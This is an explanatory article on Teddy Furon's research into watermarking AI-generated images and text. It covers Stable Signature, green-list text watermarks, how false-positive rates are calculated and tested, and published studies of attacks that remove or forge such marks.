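# Teddy Furon on the reliability limits of watermarking AI-generated content

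## Teddy Furon's work and his case for watermarking

Teddy Furon is a French computer scientist who studies digital watermarking, the practice of hiding a signal in an image, a recording or a text so that software can recognise it later. He is a research director, a senior scientific grade, at the Rennes centre of Inria, France's national institute for computer science. He worked on watermarks for multimedia long before generative AI and now applies them to the output of AI models. He favours watermarking and also publishes on ways to break it.

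The term "watermarking" comes from papermaking. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the practice to thirteenth-century Italy, where wires in the mould made the paper thinner in places, leaving a design that was visible against the light. Digital watermarking arrived in the early 1990s, when the internet made copying easy. Film studios used it to protect DVDs and to trace a leaked film back to the copy it came from. Research slowed in the 2010s as the field matured and funding moved elsewhere, then revived with image generators and large language models.

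Furon's career covers most of that history, with at least 131 papers between 1999 and 2024 according to the bibliographic page *Teddy Furon*. From 2020 to 2024 he led a research chair on the security of AI, according to LinkMedia's *SAIDA*, the project page of his team at the time. He names the project's supporters in his slides, Furon's *SAIDA*, as the French defence procurement agency, Thales, Airbus, Naval Group and the company Zama. He also gives as one motivation that "Robustness gives a false sense of Security", a remark about AI systems in general that he later applied to watermarks. He is now the contact for an Inria team on the security, traceability and auditing of AI, which dates from 2024 according to RNSR's *ARTISHAU* (2024), an entry in the French register of research units.

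His best-known work on generative AI comes from a partnership with Meta. Pierre Fernandez wrote his thesis jointly at Meta's research laboratory in Paris and at Inria, with Furon as one of three advisers. The work that followed, as listed in ML Anthology's *Furon, Teddy*, includes Stable Signature for images (2023), a watermark for cloned voices (2024), and Watermark Anything (2025), which can mark separate parts of one picture. Furon has also published with Vivien Chappelier of Imatag, a French watermarking company, including papers on language models (2023) and image forgery (2024, listed on dblp).

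Furon also spoke to a working group of MEDEF, France's main employers' federation, and the think tank La villa numeris while they were preparing *Marquer le réel* (2025), which urges companies to mark their authentic content. *Marquer le réel* puts the theoretical chance of a false positive at one in a million, and says one in a billion is possible if a less robust mark is acceptable. It doesn't attribute these figures to any of the people consulted, so they can't be treated as Furon's.

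### The basic concepts

Suppose a company's image generator adds a watermark, a faint pattern that no viewer notices, to every picture. Watermarks need not always be invisible; CNIL, the French data protection authority, stresses in *Digital watermark* that the aim is often to make the mark inseparable from its medium. The pattern depends on a secret key, a value known only to the company. A program called the detector uses the key to score a picture, then compares the score with a threshold to determine whether the mark is there.

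A detector can flag a photograph that never carried the mark, and the probability of this is the false-positive rate. It can also miss a marked picture, especially after someone has cropped or compressed it. Instead of the miss rate, researchers usually report the true-positive rate, which is the probability that the detector flags a marked picture. A higher threshold lowers both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so both are needed to judge a detector.

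Forensic detection uses no added signal. The analyst looks for traces that a camera or generator leaves by accident, such as faint regularities that appear as peaks in a plot of the image's frequencies. Furon illustrates this with a figure by Tariang and colleagues (2024) comparing six image generators. Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney v5 leave much the same peaks, while three releases of DALL·E differ greatly from one another. A forensic detector therefore depends on traces that a manufacturer can unintentionally change in the next version.

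Provenance metadata is a signed record of where a file came from, attached to the file. C2PA is the best-known standard. The record is stored alongside the content, not in it, and a picture can lose the record while circulating online. For this reason, *Marquer le réel* argues for a watermark that reunites the picture with its record.

### How Stable Signature marks a generator

Stable Signature (2023), by Fernandez, Guillaume Couairon, Hervé Jégou, Matthijs Douze and Furon, puts the watermark into the generator itself. It works on latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Such a model starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps in a compressed representation called a latent. A last network then turns the latent into an image. The method changes only this last network, which Furon calls the mapper.

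The researchers first train two networks together, without the generator. An encoder hides a 48-bit message in a picture, and a decoder has to read the message back after the picture has been cropped, compressed or similarly damaged. The researchers keep only the decoder, so the encoder's pictures don't need to look good, and they found that letting the encoder degrade them somewhat during this stage helped. A correction called whitening then reduces the correlations among the bits that the decoder reads from unmarked images, as the later error calculation requires.

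Next the team chooses one fixed message $m$ and freezes the decoder. It converts a training image into its latent $z$ and lets a copy of the mapper, $M_W$, turn the latent back into pixels. The decoder reads a message $m'$ from the result. Training adjusts the copy so as to reduce two penalties at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{message}}(m', m) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}\big(M_W(z),\, M_O(z)\big)$$

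The message penalty grows with the disagreement between the message read and the message chosen. The image penalty grows with the visible difference between the pictures that the copy and the original mapper $M_O$ make from the same latent, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much picture quality counts. In the slides for his 2024 talk *What is in the black box?*, Furon reports that this training takes about a hundred images and one minute on one GPU. Every image the model then generates carries $m$. To test a picture, one runs the decoder and counts how many of the 48 bits agree with $m$; an unmarked picture should match about half of them by chance.

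The decoder correctly read 99% of the bits in 10,000 unaltered generated images, 95% after a crop that kept a tenth of each image, and 88% after strong JPEG compression. The content of a crop matters more than its position. For example, the decoder can recover nothing from a patch of plain blue sky.

The obvious alternative is to generate the picture first and add a watermark afterwards. Furon accepts this for a model behind a company's own interface, where users never touch the code, but he calls it insecure for open-source models. His example is Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Whoever runs the program can delete the watermarking step without making the generator work any worse. Stable Signature has no such step to delete, because the same weights that generate the picture also produce the mark.

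The mark also survived common changes to a downloaded model. Rounding the mapper's weights to 4 bits, which shrinks it, left 99% of the message bits readable. Removing 60% of the weights left 95% readable, and picture quality degraded faster than the watermark. The mark is still not permanent, since someone who holds the weights can also retrain them, and a section of Fernandez's thesis covers attacks on the scheme. Because marking a model takes little compute, a provider can also fine-tune a separate copy for each licensee, with a different message in each, and later trace a picture to the licensee whose copy made it.

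### Guidance watermarking

Stable Signature requires retraining part of the model, but a newer method from Furon's group does not. *Projet COMPROMIS Lot 3* (Rosenberger, Bas and colleagues, 2026), a French research report that Furon co-authored, describes how the method turns any existing watermark applied after generation into one applied during generation, for any diffusion model. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper, *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, in January 2026, according to the home page of Enoal Gesny, a doctoral student whom Furon supervises with Eva Giboulot.

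The method uses guidance, a standard technique for diffusion models. A diffusion model removes noise in steps, and guidance nudges each step in the direction that raises some score. The score usually measures how well the picture fits the user's request. Here it comes from a watermark detector, so the emerging picture drifts towards images that the detector already classifies as marked. Neither the diffusion model nor the detector needs retraining. The method inherits the detector's robustness, and its designers can improve on it by accounting for new attacks in the guidance, without changing the detector.

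Rosenberger and colleagues place the guidance method between two older families of schemes. One family puts the mark in the random noise from which generation starts, which changes what the picture shows. The other, which includes Stable Signature, adds an invisible signal and leaves the scene unchanged. Guidance alters the picture as it forms, changing it less than the first family does and more than the second.

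Because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guidance and get unmarked images. The method therefore suits a company that serves images from its own machines. Stable Signature still has the advantage for models released to the public.

### The argument of the 2024 talk

*What is in the black box?* is Furon's talk about identifying AI models that one can query but not open, and identifying their output. He separates models that classify from models that generate, and compares forensics with watermarking for each. He makes his case for watermarking generated content on one slide. Forensics looks for "unintentional statistical traces", whereas a watermark is a "secret weak signal" added on purpose. Because designers choose the signal, they can make it easier to find and harder to damage than an unintentional trace. They also know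 how the detector should behave on unmarked content, so they can promise a false-positive rate that is, in Furon's words, "low, and provably low".

On the same slide, he lists the drawbacks of watermarking. It lowers the quality of the output, and beside this entry he has written "Definition?", presumably because the loss is hard to measure. It also requires the maker to change the generation process. This second drawback is important because a watermark detector gives no information about a generator whose owner left the mark out, while forensics works, however imperfectly, even on pictures from a company that never agreed to cooperate.

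The best-known phrase from the talk is easy to misapply. Forensics, Furon writes, is "a piece of evidence … but not a proof". He wrote it about classifiers, programs that label a picture "giant panda" or "ostrich", and about a particular task, which is to work out which known classifier sits inside a black box. With Thibault Maho and Erwan Le Merrer he had sent such black boxes ordinary images, neither too easy nor too hard, and compared the mistakes. Two variants of one model tend to fail on the same images and in the same way. The team measured this with the distance

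$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{I(Y;Z)}{H(Y,Z)}$$

where $Y$ and $Z$ are the two models' answers, $I$ is the information they share and $H$ is the information they contain together. The distance is 0 when each model's answers determine the other's and 1 when the answers are unrelated. The experiments drew on 1,081 models derived from 35 well-known ones. When the team forced a choice every time, it named the right family in 94.7% of cases after 100 queries and in 99.1% after 500.

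Furon acknowledges that these are good results, but he objects that "the error rate is not guaranteed". The team measured these percentages on the models it happened to collect, and nothing limits the error on other models.

The watermark that he and Kassem Kallas designed for classifiers in 2022 shows what he would accept as proof. The owner picks some training images, uses a secret key to give each a pseudo-random label, and trains the classifier to memorise these odd pairs. To check a suspect model later, one submits the images and counts the matches. With $c$ possible labels, an unrelated model matches each pair with probability $1/c$, so the chance of getting $m$ matches or more out of $n$ is a textbook binomial calculation. Furon expresses it in bits and calls it rarity:

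$$R = -\log_2 \mathbb{P}(M \ge m)$$

For a classifier of handwritten digits with 48 memorised pairs, the rarity was 140 bits, or one chance in $2^{140}$. In a harder case with 100 labels, attacks had left only 16% of 400 pairs intact, but the rarity was still 180 bits. The calculation relies on the randomness of the key, so it holds for suspect models that nobody has tested. However, an impostor can craft images that a stolen model mislabels in the required way and then claim to have planted them. Furon claims only that the design makes this laborious, because any change to an image also changes the label that the key assigns to it.

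The phrase refers to classifiers, but Furon applies the same reasoning to images and text, where he also contrasts a measured error rate with a guaranteed one. How far the guarantee holds in practice is a separate question.

Much of what Furon thinks has to be inferred from a few words on his slides. The demand for a verifiable error rate and the gap between robustness and security appear in full sentences in the COMPROMIS report, but he wrote it with three other authors. Only the slides give his view of which opponents a watermark can stop.

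A watermark counts as proof only if its false-positive rate is demonstrably low. Even if a mark survives cropping, compression and other ordinary edits, an attacker who knows the method may still be able to remove or forge it. Watermarks can support rules such as the EU AI Act against ordinary users of commercial products, but not against a criminal group or a state that can train its own generator. They need to be used alongside forensics, metadata and similarity search.

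## How false-positive rates are guaranteed and tested

Furon demands a provably low false-positive rate because a detector would have to check so many files. Rosenberger and colleagues, including Furon, describe two uses for watermarks on AI images: warning people on social networks and search engines that a picture is not real, and keeping AI pictures out of the training data of future generators. In both cases the detector scans billions of images, so the researchers put a low and verifiable false-positive rate before every other requirement.

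Even a low false-positive rate can make a detector unreliable when it checks many images and few are watermarked. Suppose a detector checks a billion images, of which only 1,000 are watermarked, and wrongly flags one in a million of the rest. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms, so at least half of its alarms are false. Fernandez notes in his thesis that at Facebook's scale, a rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false detections a day.

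### The calculation for images

To calculate how often Stable Signature's detector raises a false alarm, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, treat each of the 48 bits read from an unmarked picture as the toss of a fair coin. The number $M$ of bits that match the company's message then follows a binomial law, and the chance of at least $\tau$ matches is

$$\mathbb{P}(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{k=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{k}$$

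A threshold of 41 matches gives about $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$, or some 312 false alarms per billion unmarked images. A threshold of 44 gives about $7.6 \times 10^{-10}$, or fewer than one per billion. (The 2023 paper printed the formula for more than $\tau$ matches, which at 41 would understate the rate sixfold. Fernandez's thesis has the corrected version, and the published thresholds agree with it.)

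A stricter threshold makes the detector miss more watermarked pictures. After a combined crop, brightness change and JPEG compression, the decoder reads 92% of the bits correctly, an average of 44.2 out of 48. That average is barely above a threshold of 44, so many edited pictures fall short. At a false-positive rate of $10^{-9}$, the detector caught 65% of these edited pictures, against 99% of the unedited ones. With a threshold of 41, a picture could lose seven bits instead of four and still be detected, but the detector would raise about 400 times as many false alarms.

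The error also grows when the company wants to know which of $N$ customers made a picture. The detector then has to compare the picture with all $N$ customers' messages, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental match:

$$\text{FPR}(\tau, N) = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}(\tau))^N \approx N \cdot \text{FPR}(\tau)$$

The expected number of false alarms per billion unmarked images is then:

| Matches required | One message | 1,000 customers | 100,000 customers |
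|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 312 | 312,000 | 31 million |
| 44 of 48 | 0.8 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 46 of 48 | 0.004 | 4 | 418 |

To keep the overall false-positive rate below one in a million, the team used a threshold of 41 for a single message and 44 for 1,000 customers. The same formula gives 46 for 100,000 customers. In their experiment, 1,000 models made 100 pictures each, and the team added unused messages to simulate a larger customer base. With 100,000 customers, they named the right one for 98% of unedited pictures but only 40% after the combined edits. They never named a wrong customer, because such a high threshold also makes it unlikely that one customer is mistaken for another.

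### Whether the bits behave like coins

All of these figures assume that the 48 bits from an unmarked picture are independent and evenly split between 0 and 1. The raw decoder was far from this, with one bit that was 1 for 95% of unmarked pictures. Even after whitening, the most biased bit was 1 for 68% of them, compared with 52% for the most biased of 48 simulated coins. The team accepted this remaining bias because the overall error rate they measured matched the predicted rate.

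To test the formula, the researchers ran the decoder on 1.4 million ordinary photographs and compared each result with ten random messages. The observed false-positive rate matched the formula almost perfectly down to about one in a million. Below that, the formula slightly overestimated the rate, which is the safer error. They tested rates only down to $10^{-7}$, so the figure of less than one false alarm per billion relies on the formula alone.

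The count also averaged over the ten messages, so it can't rule out a high false-positive rate for a particular message. If a company's message is chosen by tossing coins, each of the 48 bits the decoder reads from a picture matches the message with probability 1/2, however biased the decoder is. The binomial law therefore holds exactly on average over all possible messages. But a company draws its message once and keeps it. If the decoder is biased towards certain bit values, a message that happens to contain those values will match too many unmarked pictures. A test on photographs also doesn't cover unmarked pictures from AI generators, which is where the team found the 68% bit.

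The team gave up some robustness to get a usable formula. HiDDeN, an older method that marks a picture after generation, kept 98% of its bits through the combined edits, compared with 92% for Stable Signature. But the team had not whitened HiDDeN's decoder, so its bits were not independent and the binomial formula did not apply.

### The measured comparison with forensics

In his thesis, Fernandez compares Stable Signature with a forensic detector by Riccardo Corvi and colleagues (2022), whose false-positive rates were orders of magnitude higher. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the forensic detector catches half of generated images at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100. A platform that receives a billion images a day would therefore wrongly flag about 10 million of them to catch half of the fakes.

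The comparison is somewhat unfair, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The researchers counted the forensic detector's false alarms but calculated the watermark's false-alarm rate. They also tested the watermark only on pictures from a model they had marked themselves, and it can't detect pictures from unmarked models.

### Green lists and the p-value of a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed biasing this draw. Their program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to label part of the vocabulary green, say a quarter of it, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the draw. The set of green tokens changes at every step, and readers don't notice the watermark.

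The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the colours for each position and counts the green tokens. In an unmarked text of $T$ tokens, each token should be green with probability $\gamma$, the green share of the vocabulary, so the count again follows a binomial law. A text's p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. If the p-values are right, a detector that flags every text with a p-value below $10^{-6}$ has a false-positive rate of $10^{-6}$.

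*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, including Furon, 2023) found that the detectors of the time produced far more false positives than their designers' formulas allowed. Earlier work had tested detectors on only about 500 unmarked texts. Even with no false positives, a sample of that size can only show that the rate is below about 0.7%. *Three Bricks* used 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and scored each with ten different keys, which gave a million tests for each setting.

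One cause was a shortcut in the statistics. The designers had replaced the binomial law with a Gaussian bell curve, in what statisticians call a z-test:

$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $s$ is the number of green tokens. The approximation is good near the middle of the curve and for long texts, but false positives lie far out in the tail. Take a text of 16 tokens with $\gamma = 1/4$. An unmarked text should have about 4 green tokens, and one with 12 lies 4.6 standard deviations above that. The Gaussian tail beyond this point is about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, while the exact binomial probability is $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$, twenty times as large. The count can fall at most 4 below its average but can rise 12 above it, so the true distribution has a longer upper tail than a symmetrical curve allows. The team's remedy was to compute the p-value from the binomial law itself.

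### The insect list

The exact test narrowed the gap but did not close it. The remaining gap came from repetition. In his talk, Furon shows the example of a Wikipedia article on *Nesothrips*, a genus of insects. Most of the article is a bulleted list of species, and each line starts with the same tokens for the line break, the bullet and the genus name. A token's colour depends only on the key and the few tokens before it, so these repeated tokens get the same colours on every line. By chance, many of them were green, so about half of the text was green instead of a quarter, and the unmarked article received a p-value of $10^{-21}$.

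The binomial formula assumes that each token is an independent draw, but the list repeats a few draws dozens of times. The fix is to score each combination of preceding tokens and current token only the first time it occurs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had mentioned this rule but had not used it in their later experiments. With this rule and the exact test, the observed false-positive rates matched the calculated ones, except that they were slightly higher when the colours did not depend on preceding tokens.

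Making the colours depend on a longer run of preceding tokens also reduces repetition, but the run would have to be much longer than eight tokens to make the old p-values reliable. A long run makes the mark fragile, because changing one word spoils the colours of all the tokens that depend on it. Fernandez and colleagues measured this fragility on chatbot answers at a false-positive rate of $10^{-5}$. When the colours depended on one preceding token, the detector caught 77% of marked answers, and 30% after the team replaced three tokens in ten at random. When the colours depended on four, the same replacement reduced detection from 76% to 3%.

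On his slides, Furon writes of the earlier results that "Their False Positive Rates are not sound!!!" and concludes that there is "No fair comparison if FPR is not fully controlled". Suppose two methods are both reported to have a rate of $10^{-5}$, but one actually flags one in every thousand unmarked texts. Its threshold is too low, so it will also catch more marked texts and look like the better watermark in a table of detection rates. The criticism is fair, but even a million tests can't confirm a rate much lower than one in a million, because at that rate they should produce only about one false alarm.

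### WaterMax and training on marked text

WaterMax (2024), by Eva Giboulot and Furon, reverses the usual order of design by starting from a fixed detector whose p-values are known. The language model writes several versions of the next chunk of text, without changing its probabilities, and the program keeps the version that the detector scores highest. Small gains add up across chunks. Choosing between drafts of a whole text would hardly work, since an unmarked draft reaches a p-value of $10^{-6}$ only about once in a million tries. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, call the method impractical for production because of the extra text the model has to generate.

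Researchers can also use p-values to test whether someone has trained a model on the output of another company's model. If that company watermarks its text, a model trained on the text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens, an effect the researchers call radioactivity. Running the ordinary detector on the new model's answers doesn't work because the effect is too weak to find in a short text. Rosenberger and colleagues summarise a study from Furon's team that devised more sensitive tests and showed how to get reliable p-values over millions of tokens. When the team had access to the suspect model, they obtained a p-value of $10^{-5}$ even though only 5% of the model's fine-tuning data was watermarked.

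Long texts make detection easier because chance fluctuations average out. If 25.2% of a million tokens are green instead of the expected 25%, the p-value is about two in a million, while the same difference would be undetectable in a 256-token text. But the test also becomes just as sensitive to bias. If repeated phrases raised the share of green tokens by 0.2 percentage points, the p-value would be the same, so the rule about scoring repeats once matters even more here than for the insect list.

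### Text detection in 2026

TextSeal, which Meta published in May 2026, also uses this approach. Fernandez is one of its lead authors, but Furon is not an author. It builds on a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner (2023) that does not colour tokens. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $v$, and the program picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave it. Averaged over keys, each token is chosen with exactly probability $p_v$. The chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ over the text. For unmarked text this sum follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact p-value. *Three Bricks* had already used this p-value in 2023.

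Sander and colleagues make the detector more sensitive by giving more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice, since nearly certain tokens carry almost no signal. The weighted sum also has an exact formula, but it is numerically unstable, so they replace it with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. They tried a Gaussian but rejected it because it missed the heavy upper tail, the same mistake *Three Bricks* had found in earlier detectors. They report that the gamma approximation is well calibrated on unmarked text, but an exact false-positive rate is guaranteed only for the unweighted score.

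### Rates that researchers count instead of calculate

Many watermarks have no formula for how unmarked content scores. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes the standard procedure as fixing an acceptable false-positive rate, such as $10^{-4}$, and estimating how unmarked images score. The estimate's quality depends on the number of unmarked images, and some recent samples are small. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) uses 100 unmarked images to set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. With a sample that size, the one or two highest scores determine the threshold. On 500 new images, the actual rate was 1.7% for the Tree-Ring method, between 2.0% and 2.8% for three others, and 3.4% for PRC.

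*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, makes the distinction that Furon wants. It calls the evidence for a low false-positive rate "analytic" if a test has a calculated error of at most $10^{-6}$ and has raised no false alarm on unmarked files. If there is no such test and the detector has simply raised no false alarms, it calls the evidence "observed". Even the benchmark's modest target of at most one false alarm in a thousand takes 3,688 independent files without a false alarm to establish by observation, which is more than the benchmark had. By the same arithmetic, one in a million takes about 3.7 million files and one in a billion about 3.7 billion. Nobody is likely to collect that many files for each new detector, so it is more practical to calculate the rate with a formula.

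Reusing test data makes a count of false positives even less reliable. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) measured false-positive rates on 5,000 unmarked texts kept apart from those used to set the thresholds. But the researchers also looked at these results while choosing between configurations, so the paper warns that its confidence intervals are "descriptive, not guarantees".

### What counts as a false positive

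Furon's guarantee fixes the false-positive rate before the share of marked content is known. Other researchers choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on a development set, a sample of marked and unmarked texts, so their false-positive rate depends on the proportion of each. In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025), the rate rose with the share of marked text in the sample. When nearly all the texts were unmarked, the chosen threshold flagged almost nothing. A platform with a different share of marked text therefore gets a threshold tuned for the wrong mixture.

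The calculated guarantee holds only if the content is independent of the secret key. An insect list on Wikipedia meets this condition because its editors knew nothing of the key. A real photograph onto which a forger has copied the mark does not, so the guarantee does not cover it. Content can also depend on the key without any forgery, as when a student quotes three paragraphs from a chatbot in an otherwise original essay. If the detector flags the essay, it has made no statistical error, because the mark is present, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote the whole essay.

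In mixed documents like this essay, some researchers look for the marked passages instead of judging the whole text, and they define the error differently. *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization* (2026) controls a token-weighted false discovery rate, the average share of highlighted tokens that carry no mark. Across 320 combinations of search method, watermark, language model and search budget, the highest rate was 4.08%, under the limit of 5%. A 5% rate may be good enough to show a teacher which paragraphs to ask about, but it can't be compared with a false-positive rate of one in a million, which is the share of all unmarked texts that are wrongly flagged.

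## Why surviving edits differs from resisting an informed attacker

The false-positive guarantee covers content whose makers know nothing about the watermark's key. Robustness tests rely on a similar assumption, because they use edits such as cropping and compression, which don't target the mark. An attacker can target the mark and leave the rest of the picture alone. A mark that survives heavy compression may therefore still be defeated by a change that nobody can see.

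Watermarking researchers treat robustness and security as separate properties. Furon wrote about security long before generative AI, for instance in *A Survey of Watermarking Security* (2005). *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) uses definitions from a 2001 paper by Ton Kalker. Under these definitions, a mark is robust if the amount of information it can carry falls gradually as the content degrades, and secure if unauthorised people can't remove, read, write or alter it.

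Security analysts usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. This assumption is strict but practical, because designs leak and a company can replace a key far more easily than a design.

### Effective key length

A 128-bit cryptographic key has $2^{128}$ possible values, and normally only one of them decrypts the message. A watermark detector, by contrast, has to recognise the mark after editing, so it may also respond to keys that are close to the true one.

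Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (2012), therefore measure security by the chance of a lucky guess. Let $P$ be the probability that a random key works as well as the true one, for example by detecting the mark in at least 95% of marked contents. The effective key length is then

$$\ell = -\log_2 P$$

and an attacker needs about $2^\ell$ guesses. If one random key in 1,024 works, the effective length is 10 bits, even if the program stores a key of 128 bits. In one older scheme that Bas and Furon describe, half of all keys work, so the effective length is a single bit.

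Furon, François Cayre and Caroline Fontaine developed an earlier measure, equivocation, in 2005. It measures how uncertain an attacker remains about the key after seeing a given number of marked contents. But it doesn't account for the detector, which determines how close a guess has to be to the real key.

Bas and Furon applied the new measure to two ways of embedding a mark for the same detector. The detector converts the content into a list of numbers, treats the list as a direction, and reports a mark if that direction lies within a fixed angle of a secret direction. The embedding method that withstood random noise better also had the longer effective key. They concluded that robustness and security are "not antagonist" in this case.

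This result compares two designs. Within each design, a stronger mark shortened the key because it moved marked content closer to the secret direction, where more neighbouring keys also detect it. For one of the designs, the key length falls towards $-\log_2$ of the false-positive rate as the mark gets stronger, so a lower false-positive rate makes the key harder to guess. The limit is about 13 bits at the rate of $10^{-4}$ used in the simulations, and would be about 20 bits at one in a million.

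An attacker who has seen marked content doesn't have to guess the key blindly. In the simulations, the effective key length collapsed once the attacker had a few marked contents to analyse. The same caveat applies to Broken Arrows, a watermark that Furon and Bas published in 2008 and that contestants tried to break in an international contest. Furon and Bas calculated that its geometry alone would give at least 1,050 bits, but the program generated its keys from a 128-bit seed, so the effective length was 128 bits. That made blind guessing hopeless during the contest, but it doesn't rule out estimating the key from marked pictures.

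### The opponents in Furon's 2024 talk

On a slide headed "Who are we fighting?", Furon sorts opponents by whether they can train their own generator. "Joe Sixpack" can't, and uses a commercial product. The law can require the product's maker to watermark its output, and the aim is to "Keep Honest People Honest". Forensics works here too, because there are plenty of pictures from a popular product to train a classifier on.

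A mafia or a belligerent nation can train its own generator without a watermark. For these opponents, Furon marks watermarking with a skull. He also marks forensics with a skull, because investigators would have too few examples to train on. He gives open-source generators only a question mark.

The slide omits people who use a commercial generator and also know how to attack its watermark. Furon addresses this danger at the end of the talk. He notes that billions of pieces of content will carry marks made with the same technique, and that an attacker who compromises it can remove the mark from a generated picture to pass it off as real, or add the mark to a real picture to pass it off as fake. The scale also helps the attacker, since every published picture is another sample for estimating the key.

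### Copying and removing learned watermarks

*Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (Kinakh, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which Furon co-wrote, found that a low false-positive rate gives no protection against a copied mark. The paper tested a scheme built on an openly available image-recognition network, which converts a picture into a list of numbers. The secret key determines which direction in that list counts as marked. The attacker had the network and one marked picture, but neither the key nor the hidden message.

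This was enough to make the detector accept other pictures as marked 100% of the time, at false-positive rates of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$ and at every level of image quality the team tried. A stricter threshold did not stop the attack because it makes accidental matches rarer, and these matches were deliberate. Keeping the key secret did not help either, because the attacker could copy the mark without learning the key.

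The team also copied marks that carried messages of 10 to 100 bits. The messages transferred perfectly when the attacker could alter the target picture more strongly, but with some errors when the changes had to be fainter. The team also tested removal, again without the key, and describes the security of such methods as "brittle". They examined only one recognition network, so the exact rates may not hold for others.

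Some newer watermarks have no secret key. Rosenberger and colleagues, including Furon, summarise two studies of such systems. Patrick Bas and Jan Butora (2025) easily removed a watermark from speech without degrading the recording. Aurélien Noirault, Butora and Bas (2025) removed a watermark from images, and could also insert it by hand with much better picture quality than the original system.

Furon co-authored both of the broken systems, Watermark Anything and AudioSeal, the 2024 watermark for cloned voices. He did not co-author either attack, but his name is on the report that describes them.

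Rosenberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the way these systems learn. Designers can train a network for robustness by damaging marked pictures and penalising it whenever it loses the mark, but nobody yet knows how to write a similar penalty for insecurity. In Watermark Anything, training for robustness even contributed to the failure. Because no key varied the mark, it was regular enough for an attacker to estimate precisely.

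### The public-detector problem

Journalists and ordinary readers can check a picture only if they have some access to a detector. But a user with unlimited access can test one change after another until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Watermarking specialists have known of such "oracle attacks" since the late 1990s, and research on fooling classifiers has since made them more efficient. Furon contributed to the theory of these attacks with Gesny and Giboulot in 2024.

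In 2025 Chloé Imadache, Giboulot and Furon proposed a compromise, which Rosenberger and colleagues summarise. The owner publishes a less accurate substitute, trained to imitate the true detector, and keeps the true one private for important or abnormal cases. The plan fails if an image that fools the substitute also fools the private detector. To measure this risk, the three researchers created many images that fooled the substitute and ran the private detector on them. They used the results to compare the security of different substitute designs.

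Rosenberger and colleagues give no transfer rates, so their account supports the test more than it supports any particular substitute. The more closely a substitute imitates the private detector, the more useful it is to the public, but presumably also to an attacker who wants to practise. A poor imitation may be safer to publish, but its false-positive rate would need its own guarantee.

Keeping every detector private would not solve the problem either. Hu et al. (2025), in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, evaded image watermarks without access to the watermarking model or its detector. A public detector would give attackers even more information.

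An ideal mark would be durable, and anyone could check it but only its owner could write it. Fairoze et al. (2025) report in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that no existing scheme had all three properties. Anyone can check C2PA metadata and outsiders can't forge it, but it is easy to lose. Learned watermarks last longer, but none lets anyone check it while preventing outsiders from forging it. Fairoze et al. proved that a scheme with all three properties could exist, but found that parts of it were not feasible to build with the deep learning methods of the time.

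### Broken Arrows against newer schemes

If learned watermarks are easy to attack, an older keyed design may do better. Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows with two learned schemes, Video Seal from Meta and TrustMark from Adobe. The comparison isn't fully independent of Furon. He is not an author, but Gesny is his doctoral student and Broken Arrows is partly his work.

They marked 200 photographs at the same strength, set every detector to a false-positive rate of one in a million, and then measured how much an attacker had to change a picture to erase the mark. The table converts their decibel figures into the typical change to a pixel on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

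| What the attacker had | Change needed to erase the mark |
|---|---|
| The complete detector | About 0.25 steps for the learned schemes, 2.5 for Broken Arrows |
| Yes-or-no answers to 2,000 queries | About five times as much for Broken Arrows as for the learned schemes |
| No detector, but feedback from a stand-in | Broken Arrows held best up to about 4.5 steps, Video Seal beyond that |
| No detector and no feedback | At least 8 steps for all three |

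A change of a quarter of a step is close to the smallest that an image file can record. Broken Arrows withstood changes ten times as large, even though Gesny and Giboulot had given the attacker its key, which would have stayed secret under Kerckhoffs's principle. They attribute the difference to the detectors. A neural network learns from a limited set of pictures and has blind spots that an attacker can exploit with a tiny change, while the geometry of Broken Arrows prevents such blind spots.

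An attacker with no access and no feedback can do little more than someone making ordinary edits to a picture. Against this attacker, the learned schemes had little or no advantage over Broken Arrows. Video Seal was marginally better, and TrustMark was the weakest of the three because it did not survive very strong JPEG compression.

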